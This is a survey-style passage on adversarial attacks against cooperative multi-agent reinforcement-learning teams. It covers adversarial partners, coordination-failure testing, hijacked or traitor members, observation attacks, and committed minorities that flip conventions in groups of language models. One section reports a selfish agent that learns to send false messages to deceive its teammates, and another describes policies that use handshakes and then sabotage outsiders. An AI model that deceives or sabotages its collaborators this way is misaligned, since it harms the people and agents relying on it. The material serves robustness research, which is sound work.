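The return attack and the regret attack should in principle find the same adversary. If the victim always collects green, an adversary that collects red gives it both the lowest return and the highest regret. Any difference in results must therefore come from how well each search works in practice, and the training curves support this. Lauffer and colleagues write that the regret attack finds weaknesses consistently and the return attack does not.

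The helper may be the reason. In the corridor, with a victim that always keeps left, the return attack pushes the adversary to the right with a constant slope of −1. In the regret attack, with a helper that keeps left with probability $h$, the slope of the regret in $q$ is $2h-2$. The push is equally strong at the start, when $h$ is around one half, but doubles as the adversary drifts right and the helper follows. The return attack offers no comparable reward for a half-formed convention. This explanation is a guess from a toy case, and the regret attack was not harsher against every victim. The victim trained on regret without a manipulator scored 0.50 under the regret attack and 0.42 under the return attack.

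Victims trained against constrained adversaries were the most robust. The victim from regret training with a manipulator lost only about a tenth of its score under either rational attack. The victim from return-minimising training with a manipulator scored higher under attack than in training, presumably because its training adversary kept adapting to it. The diversity victim scored barely higher than the self-play victim under the regret attack, although the same method did well in ordinary cross-play. The diversity victim may depend on watching its partner, which this version of the game prevents.

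Three victims say little about conventions. Unrestricted adversaries had sabotaged their training, so two of them learned nothing and the third learned little.

The high scores also call for caution. A victim that carries one coin of each colour matches any partner half the time, and if nothing reveals the partner's colour, no victim can guarantee more than 0.5 (assuming the reward is at most about 1 per episode, as the scores suggest). Two victims still scored 0.72 and 0.84 under the stronger attack. They may pick up clues about their partner, for instance from which coins have disappeared. The attack may also have failed to find the worst partner, which is more likely because partner-play gives the adversary some reward for matching the victim. Every figure in the two rational columns is an upper bound on the victim's worst-case score, and after the drop from 0.96 to 0.16 it would be rash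 to treat any of them as the true minimum.

### Where the search has worked so far

All of these games have two players and are small by current standards. The networks in Overcooked and the coin game have two layers of 64 units. The method is slower than its ordinary counterparts because each manipulator is another policy to train, and computing its gradient requires differentiating through another agent's learning. In the diversity version, manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues expect the computation to grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents being trained, but not otherwise to worsen with the size of the problem. Their runs took between a minute and 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

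The policies' lack of memory is a more serious gap. In the paper's formal setting, they respond only to the current observation, which Lauffer and colleagues suggest may explain unexpected results in a simplified Hanabi. A cook without memory can't recall that its partner went the other way a moment ago, and a coin collector that can neither see nor remember its partner has almost no means of adapting. Some of the brittleness in these experiments may come from these restrictions rather than from self-play. The method allows policies with memory, and attacking those would better test whether a capable agent can notice an unfamiliar convention and adjust.

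### Looking for disagreement inside the team

Another approach needs much less computation because it trains no adversary. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting states in which a trained team is likely to fail on its own. Its method, DisQ, applies to agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the return for each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Because teammates share a reward, their highest estimates should be about the same. If one agent's highest estimate in a state is 100 and its teammate's is 20, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

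DisQ adds up these differences over all pairs of agents. With $o_i$ for what agent $i$ observes in state $s$,

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Big| .$$

The tester runs an episode from a state only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues use 25 trial episodes to set the threshold so that about 10% of random starting states exceed it. Computing $D(s)$ takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, which saves time when episodes are slow to run.

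The tests of DisQ used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, an agent that can't move tells another which landmark to go to. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins within a time limit, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a wizard heals a knight who fights zombies. Each environment had one trained team whose members share a network and another whose members have separate networks.

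An episode counted as a failure if its return fell in the worst 5% of what random testing produced for the same team. Gross and colleagues added DisQ to random testing and to a genetic search, which breeds new starting positions from those that gave the lowest returns. The table gives the share of executed episodes that failed, for two-agent teams. (Random testing can exceed 5% because many episodes tie at the cut-off.)

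| Environment and networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Simple Spread, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
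| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ works best in Speaker Listener, where it roughly doubles the failure rate of either search. With separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. Larger gaps also went with worse results in two-agent Simple Spread. As Gross and colleagues raised the threshold, the average return of the episodes chosen from random states fell at almost every step.

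DisQ doesn't help consistently in other settings. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, adding DisQ to random testing lowered the failure rate to 3.4%, and genetic search found far more failures without DisQ (20.7%) than with it (5.9%). The method also depends on accurate value estimates. For partly trained teams with a shared network, states with large gaps often led to fewer failures than random states.

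DisQ made no difference in Knight Wizard Zombies. The agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in return, so a test that looks only at the start can predict almost nothing about the outcome. To see what DisQ was missing, Gross and colleagues tracked the gap throughout 5,000 episodes per team. In this game, the gap never exceeded the threshold in 63% of failures with separate networks and 85% with a shared network. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures had a gap at the start and another 60% developed one later, so watching the gap during play could catch many more. This would not help a team with a shared network, because its gap crossed the threshold about as often in successful episodes as in failed ones.

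A low return also doesn't prove that coordination failed, since one agent may have played badly. Gross and colleagues checked this by counting collisions in two-agent Simple Spread. With separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22% and 16%, so collisions were much less strongly associated with failure.

Some gaps in expected return may not reflect a mistake. In Speaker Listener, the speaker observes the goal, but the listener has no information about it until it receives a message, so two well-coordinated agents could reasonably estimate different returns. DisQ also needs each agent's own action values, which many widely used algorithms, including PPO and MAPPO, don't provide. An unknown partner that reveals only its actions doesn't provide them either.

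A more serious limitation for exploited conventions is that DisQ can miss errors that both agents share. Two corridor agents that both keep left each expect a return of 1, so DisQ finds no gap, even though either would fail with a partner that keeps right. If one is replaced with an agent trained to keep right, both still expect 1, but they collide because each one's estimate is based on a partner that keeps to the same side as it does. Even the failures DisQ does catch can involve shared error. In one flagged state of Simple Spread, both agents expected a return of around −40, with estimates only 4.5 apart, but the actual return was −83.

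## What can a hostile or selfish member do to a trained team?

An adversarial partner makes up half of a two-member team, but in a team of ten the other nine can still coordinate with one another, so an adversary usually has to change their behavior to do serious damage. It also harms the team just by not doing its share of the work. A fall in the team's score may come from either effect, and most studies of hostile team members don't separate them.

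Separating them takes one extra measurement. Let $J_{\text{full}}$ be the intact team's average score, $J_{\text{idle}}$ its score when one member does nothing, and $J_{\text{adv}}$ its score when an adversary controls that member. Then

$$J_{\text{full}}-J_{\text{adv}}=(J_{\text{full}}-J_{\text{idle}})+(J_{\text{idle}}-J_{\text{adv}}).$$

When an adversary replaces a teammate, the team loses a useful member and also suffers extra harm from the adversary's behaviour. Comparing the adversary with an idle member separates these two effects. If a team wins 90% of its games when intact, 60% with an idle member and 20% with an adversary, the missing teammate accounts for 30 points of the loss and the adversary's behaviour for 40. A member that moves at random is a useful second control, because an idle member can be unusually harmful if it blocks a narrow passage. Neither control distinguishes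 exploitation of the team's conventions from sabotage, since an adversary can also do extra harm by getting in everyone's way.

### Misleading a team through one member

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack in which one team member misleads the rest. The name comes from minority influence, the process in social psychology by which a few people change the views of a majority. The attacker controls one member but can't choose which, and it doesn't know the victims' networks or rewards. It trains this member in a simulator that reveals the full state of the game, but once deployed, the member acts only on its local observations.

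Attacking a team is harder than attacking a single victim. Every member reacts to every other, so it is hard to tell which changes in the victims' behaviour the adversary caused. Confusing one victim may also achieve little if the others compensate for its odd moves.

For the first problem, Li and colleagues start from mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two agents' actions are related. It uses entropy, $H$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. With $a_\alpha$ for the adversary's action, $a_\nu$ for the victims' current actions and $a'_i$ for the next action of victim $i$,

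$$I(a_\alpha;a'_i\mid s,a_\nu)=H(a'_i\mid s,a_\nu)-H(a'_i\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha).$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the victim's next action minus the entropy that remains once the adversary's action is known. It is symmetric, which makes it a poor guide for an attacker. Suppose a victim ought to advance. One adversary chooses between two moves with equal probability, and the victim always advances after one and always retreats after the other. The first entropy is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Another adversary always makes the same move, after which the victim advances or retreats with equal probability. Both entropies are now 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Yet the victim retreats half the time in both cases, so the disruption is the same.

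Li and colleagues therefore keep only the first term, which is 1 bit for both adversaries. They argue against the second term because the victims' policies are fixed, so an adversary can most easily increase mutual information by going along with what the victims were going to do anyway. In their experiments, adding a reward for mutual information often made the attack weaker than the plain attack of Gleave and colleagues, and giving that reward more weight made the attack weaker still.

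The second problem is that an unpredictable victim is not necessarily a harmful one. To solve it, a second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, picks a target action for each victim at every step. A separate network predicts what the victims will do. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that victim $i$ takes its target action, averaged over the adversary's possible moves, the adversary in a game with a fixed menu of actions receives the bonus

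$$-\sum_i 2(1-p_i).$$

Raising one victim's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 is therefore worth 1 point. The oracle receives the adversary's reward from the game, so it learns by trial and error which combinations of victim actions harm the team most and which of those the adversary can bring about. The oracle plays no part after training.

The adversary gets the same bonus even if a victim was going to take the target action anyway, because the bonus doesn't compare the victims' behaviour with what they would have done in an intact team. This matters little for training, where the adversary only has to compare its own options, but it means that a high bonus doesn't prove the adversary influenced the victims.

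### Robots, soldiers and joints

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between all the robots, including itself, so it could score by driving away. Under four rival attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine joined the adversary instead of the group.

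That single defection affects many pairs of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs, of which 9 are far apart if one robot leaves and 16 if two leave together. On the real robots, the new attack scored an average of 5.43 points higher than the best competing attack over ten trials each, a statistically significant difference. But eight of the nine victims still gathered successfully.

The simulated tests included six battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each soldier on one side is a separate agent and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary drew some of its teammates back, so the team reached the enemy in two groups instead of one. The marines, which normally kill enemies one at a time, also spread their fire over several. This behaviour fits the oracle's targets, which directed some victims north while others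 headed east and later gave different victims different enemies to shoot.

Concentrated fire is at least partly a convention, because often any of several enemies would do as the first target if everyone shoots the same one. The battle is therefore the paper's best sign that an adversary can break a team's shared expectations. But after the first teammates to arrive had died, the adversary also walked up to the enemy and got itself killed. Its reward counted allied losses, so its own death presumably increased its reward, and it could die without influencing any other agent.

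The other six tasks divide the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, which have to make it move quickly. A hostile agent can slow the whole robot with the joints it controls, without misleading the other agents, so these tasks provide weaker evidence of influence.

The new attack beat its rivals in 10 of the 12 simulated tasks. Every rival also took over the same member, so the loss of that teammate can't explain the advantage. Removing either the one-way measure or the targets weakened the attack in both tasks where Li and colleagues tried it. These results don't show how much of the total damage comes from influence, because Li and colleagues report the adversary's reward instead of the team's score before and after the attack, and none of their comparisons uses an idle or random member.

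Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) criticise the study for this in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their own experiments, they report, making one team member act at random could severely increase the failure rate, though they give no figure. If that is typical, much of the damage from a hijacked member may require no learned attack.

### Traitors added to an intact team

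One way around the problem is to leave the original team complete and add the adversary to it. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this with teams of six or eight marines that had learned to fight an equal number of enemies. It added one, two or three traitors, which were on the team's side but earned the negative of its reward. The traitors couldn't shoot their teammates, but they could bump into them and change what those teammates saw. Training the traitors requires the victims' reward and positions, but not their networks.

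Chen and colleagues found that traitors learn slowly from this reward alone, because it is hard to connect a small movement with a battle lost much later. They added a bonus for moving the victims into unfamiliar positions. They measured unfamiliarity by training one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error, $\Phi(s)$, is larger for positions that are new or rare in training, so it serves as a novelty score.

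A bonus for novelty alone could distract the traitors from defeating the team. Chen and colleagues therefore reward changes in novelty, paying $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ at each step. Over an episode with steps 0 to $K$, nearly all of these payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{K+1}\Phi(s_{K+1})-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

since they set $\Phi$ to 0 at the end. The total depends only on the starting position, which the traitors don't control, so the best policy for a traitor is the same with or without the bonus. Any advantage over traitors trained without it must come from a better search.

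Chen and colleagues also tested traitors that stand still and traitors that move at random, two controls missing from the marine battles of Li and colleagues. Without traitors, the six marines won almost every battle. One trained traitor lowered their win rate more than either control did, and this held for all three standard algorithms used to train the marines. Adding more traitors lowered it further, and the advantage of the novelty bonus was clearest with two or three. Chen and colleagues present the win rates as training curves, without a table of final scores.

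The remaining explanation is the way the trained traitors move. The team has not lost a teammate here, because all the original marines are still fighting, and the controls rule out the mere presence of an extra soldier. The traitors collide with their teammates at the start, then go back and forth at the edge of the teammates' field of view. Chen and colleagues believe the collisions put the marines in situations they never met in training, where their learned strategy no longer works.

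A traitor that keeps pushing marines out of formation would hinder any team. To show that the marines' learned habits were at fault, Chen and colleagues would need to train a new team alongside the same traitors and see whether it could win. Movement at the edge of the field of view is better evidence of misdirection, because it blocks nobody.

### Bystanders

Peng and colleagues study adversaries that belong to neither side. They are neutral units in a StarCraft battle and other cars on the road in a driving simulator. The adversaries don't know the victims' networks, rewards or observations, and they see only part of the game, but they learn at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded.

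Such sparse feedback makes learning difficult, so Peng and colleagues train a network with memory to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome. Its estimates have to add up to the final result. The adversaries earn reward both for damaging the victims and for delaying their task.

| Task | Victims | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 1 | 100% | 4% |
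| One walker against 30 small enemies | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 8 | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed unit of ten against ten | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 72% | 28% |

(The introduction to the paper gives smaller drops for the two driving tasks, 80 and 40 points instead of 88 and 44.)

No team loses a member in these tests. The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so they didn't fail because such units were new to them. The scores without attack would serve as a random control if those battles included the same randomly moving units, but Peng and colleagues don't say whether they did.

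These are the largest measured losses among the studies of hostile members and bystanders, but the first two rows show why they are weak evidence about conventions. A lone marine has no teammates, so the neutral units can't be breaking a convention within its team, yet its success rate fell as far as that of a team of eight. On the road, a car that stops in the middle of an intersection would delay any driver, and the adversaries' reward for delay encourages them to stop there.

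### Making teammates disagree

If coordination depends on shared expectations, an attacker might do more damage by making teammates disagree than by misleading them all in the same way. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) tested this idea in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacks add small errors to what the agents observe rather than controlling any member, so they are not adversarial policies in the sense of Gleave and colleagues. The attacks are a useful contrast because the whole team keeps trying to succeed.

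In the first attack, the attacker can read and alter the agents' observations, but knows nothing about their actions, rewards or networks. It trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of the others, which is fairly easy when teammates are looking at the same scene. It then alters the observations, within a size limit, to make the predictions as wrong as possible. Observations from only 1,000 steps of play were enough to train the prediction network.

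In the second attack, the attacker can't even read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of small positive and negative errors to each agent's input. For four agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be

$$(+,+,+,+),\quad(+,-,+,-),\quad(+,+,-,-),\quad(+,-,-,+).$$

Any two of these match in exactly half their positions, so the errors that any two agents receive point in unrelated directions. Opposite errors would separate two agents further, but three agents can't all receive errors that are opposite to one another.

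Random-sign noise is the natural control for the fixed patterns because its errors are the same size and it also requires no knowledge of the team. Any difference in damage must therefore come from the pattern. The fixed patterns did more damage than the noise in foraging and warehouse tasks, but barely more in three of six StarCraft battles.

Andam and colleagues also compare ordinary foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid, with a version in which all the agents must act on the food at the same time to collect it. The table shows how much longer the agents took under the first attack, at one intermediate error size.

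| Grid and field of view | Ordinary version | All must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | +52% | +104% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid | +12% | +23% |
| 8 × 8, two squares around | +32% | +139% |
| 10 × 10, two squares around | +14% | +66% |

The delay was about two to five times as large when the agents had to act together. The pattern is less regular at other sizes of error, and at the largest size the agents on the fully visible 8 × 8 grid lost more time in the ordinary version. The larger delay could also have another cause, since a task that needs every agent is delayed more when any one of them makes a mistake, even if the agents do not disagree.

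### A selfish agent that learns to lie

The attackers described so far gain nothing in the original game when the team fails. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed that a member that only seeks more reward for itself can hurt a team just as badly.

They first trained cooperative teams whose members send messages to nearby teammates. The messages are lists of numbers with no preassigned meaning, so the agents develop their own code. In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid, and each earns reward for entering a cell that nobody has visited. A second version rewards only the cells on one side of the grid. In path planning, 16 agents have to reach separate destinations without sharing a cell, and each earns reward for every step it spends at its destination.

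Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with an agent that maximises its own reward, and kept the other members' policies fixed. They trained this agent once with messages and once without. Finally, they resumed training the teammates alongside it. The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task | Agent | Intact team | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, with messages | After the team adapts |
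|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Teammates | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| One-sided coverage | Teammates | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Teammates | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

A selfish agent that can't send messages serves as a control, which most other studies lack. In coverage, each teammate loses 21.5 points when the selfish agent can send messages and 8.5 when it can't, so messages account for about 60% of the loss. They account for 70% in one-sided coverage and 95% in path planning. The rest of the loss in each task comes from losing a cooperative teammate.

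The selfish agent's messages mislead its teammates because the team has learned a shared code and relies on it. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had observed from the message it sent. The decoder's accuracy in the coverage task fell from 0.82 to 0.29 (1 is perfect) when they applied it to the selfish agent's messages. Interpreted in the team's code, those messages described a false map. The teammates' own estimates of which cells were covered also became wrong. If they avoid cells they believe someone has visited, the selfish agent can collect the reward there.

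The agent benefited from deceiving its teammates because it competed with them for a limited number of unvisited cells, not because it was rewarded for deceiving or harming them. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the grid so that the agents no longer competed, the ability to send manipulative messages made no difference to performance.

Lying also lowered the teammates' combined reward by far more than it raised the selfish agent's. In path planning, the selfish agent earned 8.6 points more than a member of the intact team, while its 15 teammates lost about 300 points in total. In all three tasks, the deceived teammates did worse than teams trained without communication, which averaged 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4.

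Once the teammates adapted, they recovered between 71% and 90% of their loss, and the selfish agent earned less than it had when silent. This recovery is good evidence of exploitation, because the teammates could do well alongside the same agent after changing only their own behaviour. Trusting messages had lost each teammate at least 15 points in every task, measured as cooperative regret.

The result is a limited guide to real attackers. The selfish agent learned its messages by calculating how they would change its teammates' actions, which requires access to the teammates' networks. The teammates adapted to one particular liar. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work, so it is unclear whether the agent would have found new lies.

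### Attacks on shared beliefs

A deceptive member can also profit without competing for the team's reward. In *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a preliminary draft, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) give the example of a mediator who prolongs a dispute because he sells something that gains value while negotiations are stalled. They also argue that three methods inspired by human social intelligence create new openings for attack.

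One method gives the agents a public belief, which is a shared estimate of everyone's private information based on what all of them have seen. An attacker who corrupts this estimate can mislead the agents even if their observations are accurate. Another method, mean-field learning, helps an agent cope with a crowd by letting it respond to the crowd's average instead of to each member. Fujimoto and Pedersen warn that many small changes could shift the average without any one of them looking suspicious. If an attacker changes the observations of $n$ out of $N$ agents by $\delta$ each, the average moves by

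$$\frac{n}{N}\,\delta .$$

The formula also shows that averaging offers some protection against a single compromised member. In a crowd of 100, changing one agent's observation moves the average by only a hundredth of that change.

The third target is learning in sequential social dilemmas, where agents repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. An attacker could make each agent believe the others are about to defect, so that the agent defects first. Fujimoto and Pedersen outline an idealised version of this attack, in which the attacker makes small changes to a victim's network and earns reward whenever cooperation fails.

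They tested only the attack on public beliefs. In their trading game, two players each receive one of 12 items and send one of 12 signals. Each then requests a trade, and both score 1 if the two requests match the items they hold. There are $12!$, or about 479 million, ways to give each item its own signal, so the players need a convention. After 1,000 episodes, almost all the normal groups had learned to trade perfectly. Groups whose beliefs the attacker had altered during training did so much less often, and larger changes did more harm.

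This attack is quite different from a hostile teammate breaking an established convention. The attacker had access to the players' networks and interfered while they were still learning, so it prevented a convention from forming. The changes were also large, at least 0.3 for beliefs that lie between 0 and 1. Without a comparison group that received random changes of the same size, the experiment can't show whether the attack worked because its changes were well chosen or whether any changes that large would have spoiled the training.

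### Replacing a convention

A hostile group may want to change a convention instead of making coordination fail. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in groups of language models. The models met in pairs, each chose a name, and they were rewarded if the names matched. The group came to share one name even though each model saw only its own encounters. The experimenters then added a committed minority that always used a different name, and when the minority was large enough, the whole group switched to that name.

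These minorities are scripted to repeat one choice whatever the others do, and no learning process searched for a weakness in the group.

A version of the corridor game shows how such a simple script can succeed. Suppose a large population meets in random pairs, and each ordinary agent keeps to the side that most of its last five partners used. Everyone keeps left except a committed fraction $f$ that always keeps right. If $x$ is the total share of agents keeping right, its next value is

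$$x'=f+(1-f)\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}x^k(1-x)^{5-k}.$$

With $f=0.1$, an ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance of meeting three or more right-keepers among its first five partners, and $x$ settles at about 0.11. With $f=0.2$, the chance is about 6%. The agents that meet that many also start keeping right, so the others meet right-keepers more often, and eventually the whole population switches.

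The larger minority succeeds because each agent uses five encounters to estimate how many others keep right. If those estimates had been correct, neither minority would have changed the agents' behavior, because keeping right is the better choice only when more than half the population does it.

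## Does training with a population of partners make conventions robust?

Self-play leaves an agent brittle because the agent never trains with a partner that follows a different convention. The obvious remedy is population-based training, in which the agent learns with a set of different partners. If some partners keep left and others keep right, the agent can't score well by relying on either convention.

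How much this helps depends on the partners. Suppose two agents pass each other in the corridor five times in a row and remember the earlier rounds. A fraction $f$ of the training partners always keep left, and the rest always keep right. An agent that always keeps left averages $5f$ points. An agent that opens on the left and then copies its partner's last move can lose only the opening round, so it averages $f+4$. Watching the partner is therefore worth

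$$(f+4)-5f=4(1-f).$$

If half the partners keep left and half keep right, that is 2 points out of 5. If nine in ten keep left, it is only 0.4 points, and if they all keep left, it is zero, regardless of the number of partners. In the original one-round corridor, even an equal split wouldn't help, because the agent has to choose before it can learn anything about its partner.

### Partners that differ only on the surface

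Early methods relied largely on chance to produce different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, the method of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trains 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds, for a billion steps each. It keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, fully trained, and the one whose reward came closest to half the final level. A new agent then learns to work with partners drawn from these 96 frozen policies. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (2023) also rewards the population for acting unpredictably as a whole, and trains the new agent more often with the partners that are hardest for it to work with.

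None of these methods guarantees a new convention. Two seeds can settle on the same one, as Lauffer and colleagues' self-play cooks often did in the cramped kitchen. A half-trained cook is less skilled than the finished cook but may divide the work in the same way. A bonus for unpredictability rewards any difference in behaviour, even one that leaves the convention unchanged, such as taking a different route to the same pot.

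In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) reran these methods in Overcooked and tested the resulting agents with four scripted cooks not used in training. The populations from different seeds and from Fictitious Co-Play consisted mainly of cooks that fetch onions. Agents trained with them never put an onion in a pot, and in every run they scored zero with at least one of the scripted cooks. Agents from Maximum Entropy training loaded an average of 0.2 onions per game. The members of these populations may have moved around the kitchen differently, but nearly all did the same job, so the agents trained with them learned to leave that job to their partners.

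Teiletche and colleagues instead asked a language model to describe different styles of play and then write a program for each. This let them vary the number of distinct partners while keeping the training pool at eight and the amount of training fixed. With one or two distinct partners, every trained agent scored around zero with at least one test cook. With three or more, the worst score rose to an average of up to 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average reward by 34%, and further ones added little. Since the pool size never changed, the variety of partners must have caused the improvement.

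*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a small game in which rewarding different actions can fail to produce meaningfully different conventions. Two players each make three moves, left or right, without seeing each other's. They score $S$ if the first player's opening move and the second player's final move are both left. They score $G$ if those two moves are both right and all the others are left. Anything else scores 0. Of the 64 sequences, 16 earn $S$ and only one earns $G$. The 16 that earn $S$ are all compatible with one another because they differ only in moves that don't affect the score.

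Sarkar and colleagues trained two conventions with a bonus for differing in their actions. Neither convention settled on $G$ in any of ten training runs. The two could earn the bonus by differing only in moves that don't matter, and a new agent trained with them would then have learned nothing about partners that play for $G$.

### Incompatibility as a measure of difference

Adversarial diversity replaces the comparison of actions with a comparison of scores. Two conventions count as different if their followers do well among themselves and badly with each other. Given a set $D$ of existing conventions, a new policy $\pi_n$ maximises

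$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\max_{\pi\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on cross-play. In the left–right game with $\alpha=1$, if the existing convention earns $S$, another convention of the same kind is worth $S-S=0$ and the one that earns $G$ is worth $G-0=G$. Sarkar and colleagues found that the second convention now consistently settled on $G$.

The objective has a justification in terms of future partners. Suppose a designer answers each new partner with whichever policy in $D$ works best with it. If a partner that plays like $\pi_n$ turns up with probability $p(\pi_n)$, adding $\pi_n$ to the set raises the expected score by at least

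$$p(\pi_n)\Big(J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{\pi\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi)\Big).$$

The training objective leaves out $p(\pi_n)$, the probability that a partner follows policy $\pi_n$, which nobody knows in advance. A policy that no sensible partner would follow can therefore still get a full score, and training easily finds such policies.

The usual trick is a handshake, an early action that lets an agent recognize a partner with the same training. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook starts the game by leaving a plate in an odd place. A partner with the same training picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. Any other partner ignores it, and the cook sabotages the game. The handshake takes the pair a few seconds in self-play and brings the cross-play score close to zero, even if the cook and the other partner would otherwise have used the same convention. An agent that trains with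 this cook may learn to pick up the plate, but it learns no new way of sharing the kitchen.

A handshake works because the policy can use the game so far to distinguish self-play, where training rewards a high score, from cross-play, where it rewards a low one. Handshakes could not arise in the left–right game because neither player sees what the other does. In most games players see each other's actions, so the training method has to prevent handshakes.

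### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) developed one repair, ADVERSITY, for the card game Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in rank order and scores a point for each card stacked, up to 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own.

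On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. It uses up one of eight hint tokens, and a discard returns one. A team loses one of its three lives when it plays a card that fits no stack, and it scores 0 if it loses all three. Because hints are scarce, strong pairs develop conventions that give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

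ADVERSITY builds on off-belief learning, an earlier method for stopping arbitrary meanings from forming. In self-play, a policy might happen to hint at colours more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner learns to play a card after such a hint, and both earn a reward, which reinforces the accidental meaning. Off-belief learning prevents this by redealing the hidden cards before it rewards a move. It picks a new hand that fits what the player has seen, assuming that a random player made all earlier moves. Playing the hinted card is then worthwhile only if the hint's literal content makes the card likely to be playable.

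ADVERSITY trains a new policy to differ from a reference bot. At every step, with probability $\lambda$, the algorithm deals the hidden cards as if the reference bot had made all the earlier moves, has that bot make the next move, and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise the new policy partners with itself and the reward counts normally. Nothing in the game so far indicates which of the two will happen next, so the policy can't use a handshake to identify its next partner.

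Training goes through seven levels, and at each one the agent interprets past moves using the policy from the level below. Cui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25 at the first level and lower it by 0.08 at each further level until it reaches 0. The last levels therefore include no reward for being different, yet the final policy keeps its incompatible convention.

Cui and colleagues trained policies to differ from four reference bots. Rank Bot favours hints about rank, Color Bot favours hints about colour, Clone Bot imitates human players, and the fourth was trained with off-belief learning. For comparison, they also trained policies with plain adversarial diversity, in which a quarter of games were played in full with the reference bot and with the reward reversed. All the new policies scored about 24 in self-play. The table gives their average scores with the reference bot and with policies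 from other runs of the same method. It also counts sabotage, meaning cards a policy played even though earlier hints had shown they would not fit.

| Reference bot | Score with the bot, plain | Score with the bot, ADVERSITY | Score between runs, plain | Score between runs, ADVERSITY | Sabotage per game, plain | Sabotage per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 24.09 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
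| Color Bot | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.36 | 10.93 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 7.48 | 6.22 | 21.38 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief bot | 0.00 | 9.07 | 3.39 | 8.33 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

The plain policies sabotaged their games with the bots, and the resulting scores, taken alone, make them look more diverse than ADVERSITY's policies. ADVERSITY's policies rarely sabotaged games, doing so at about the off-belief bot's self-play rate of 0.057 times per game.

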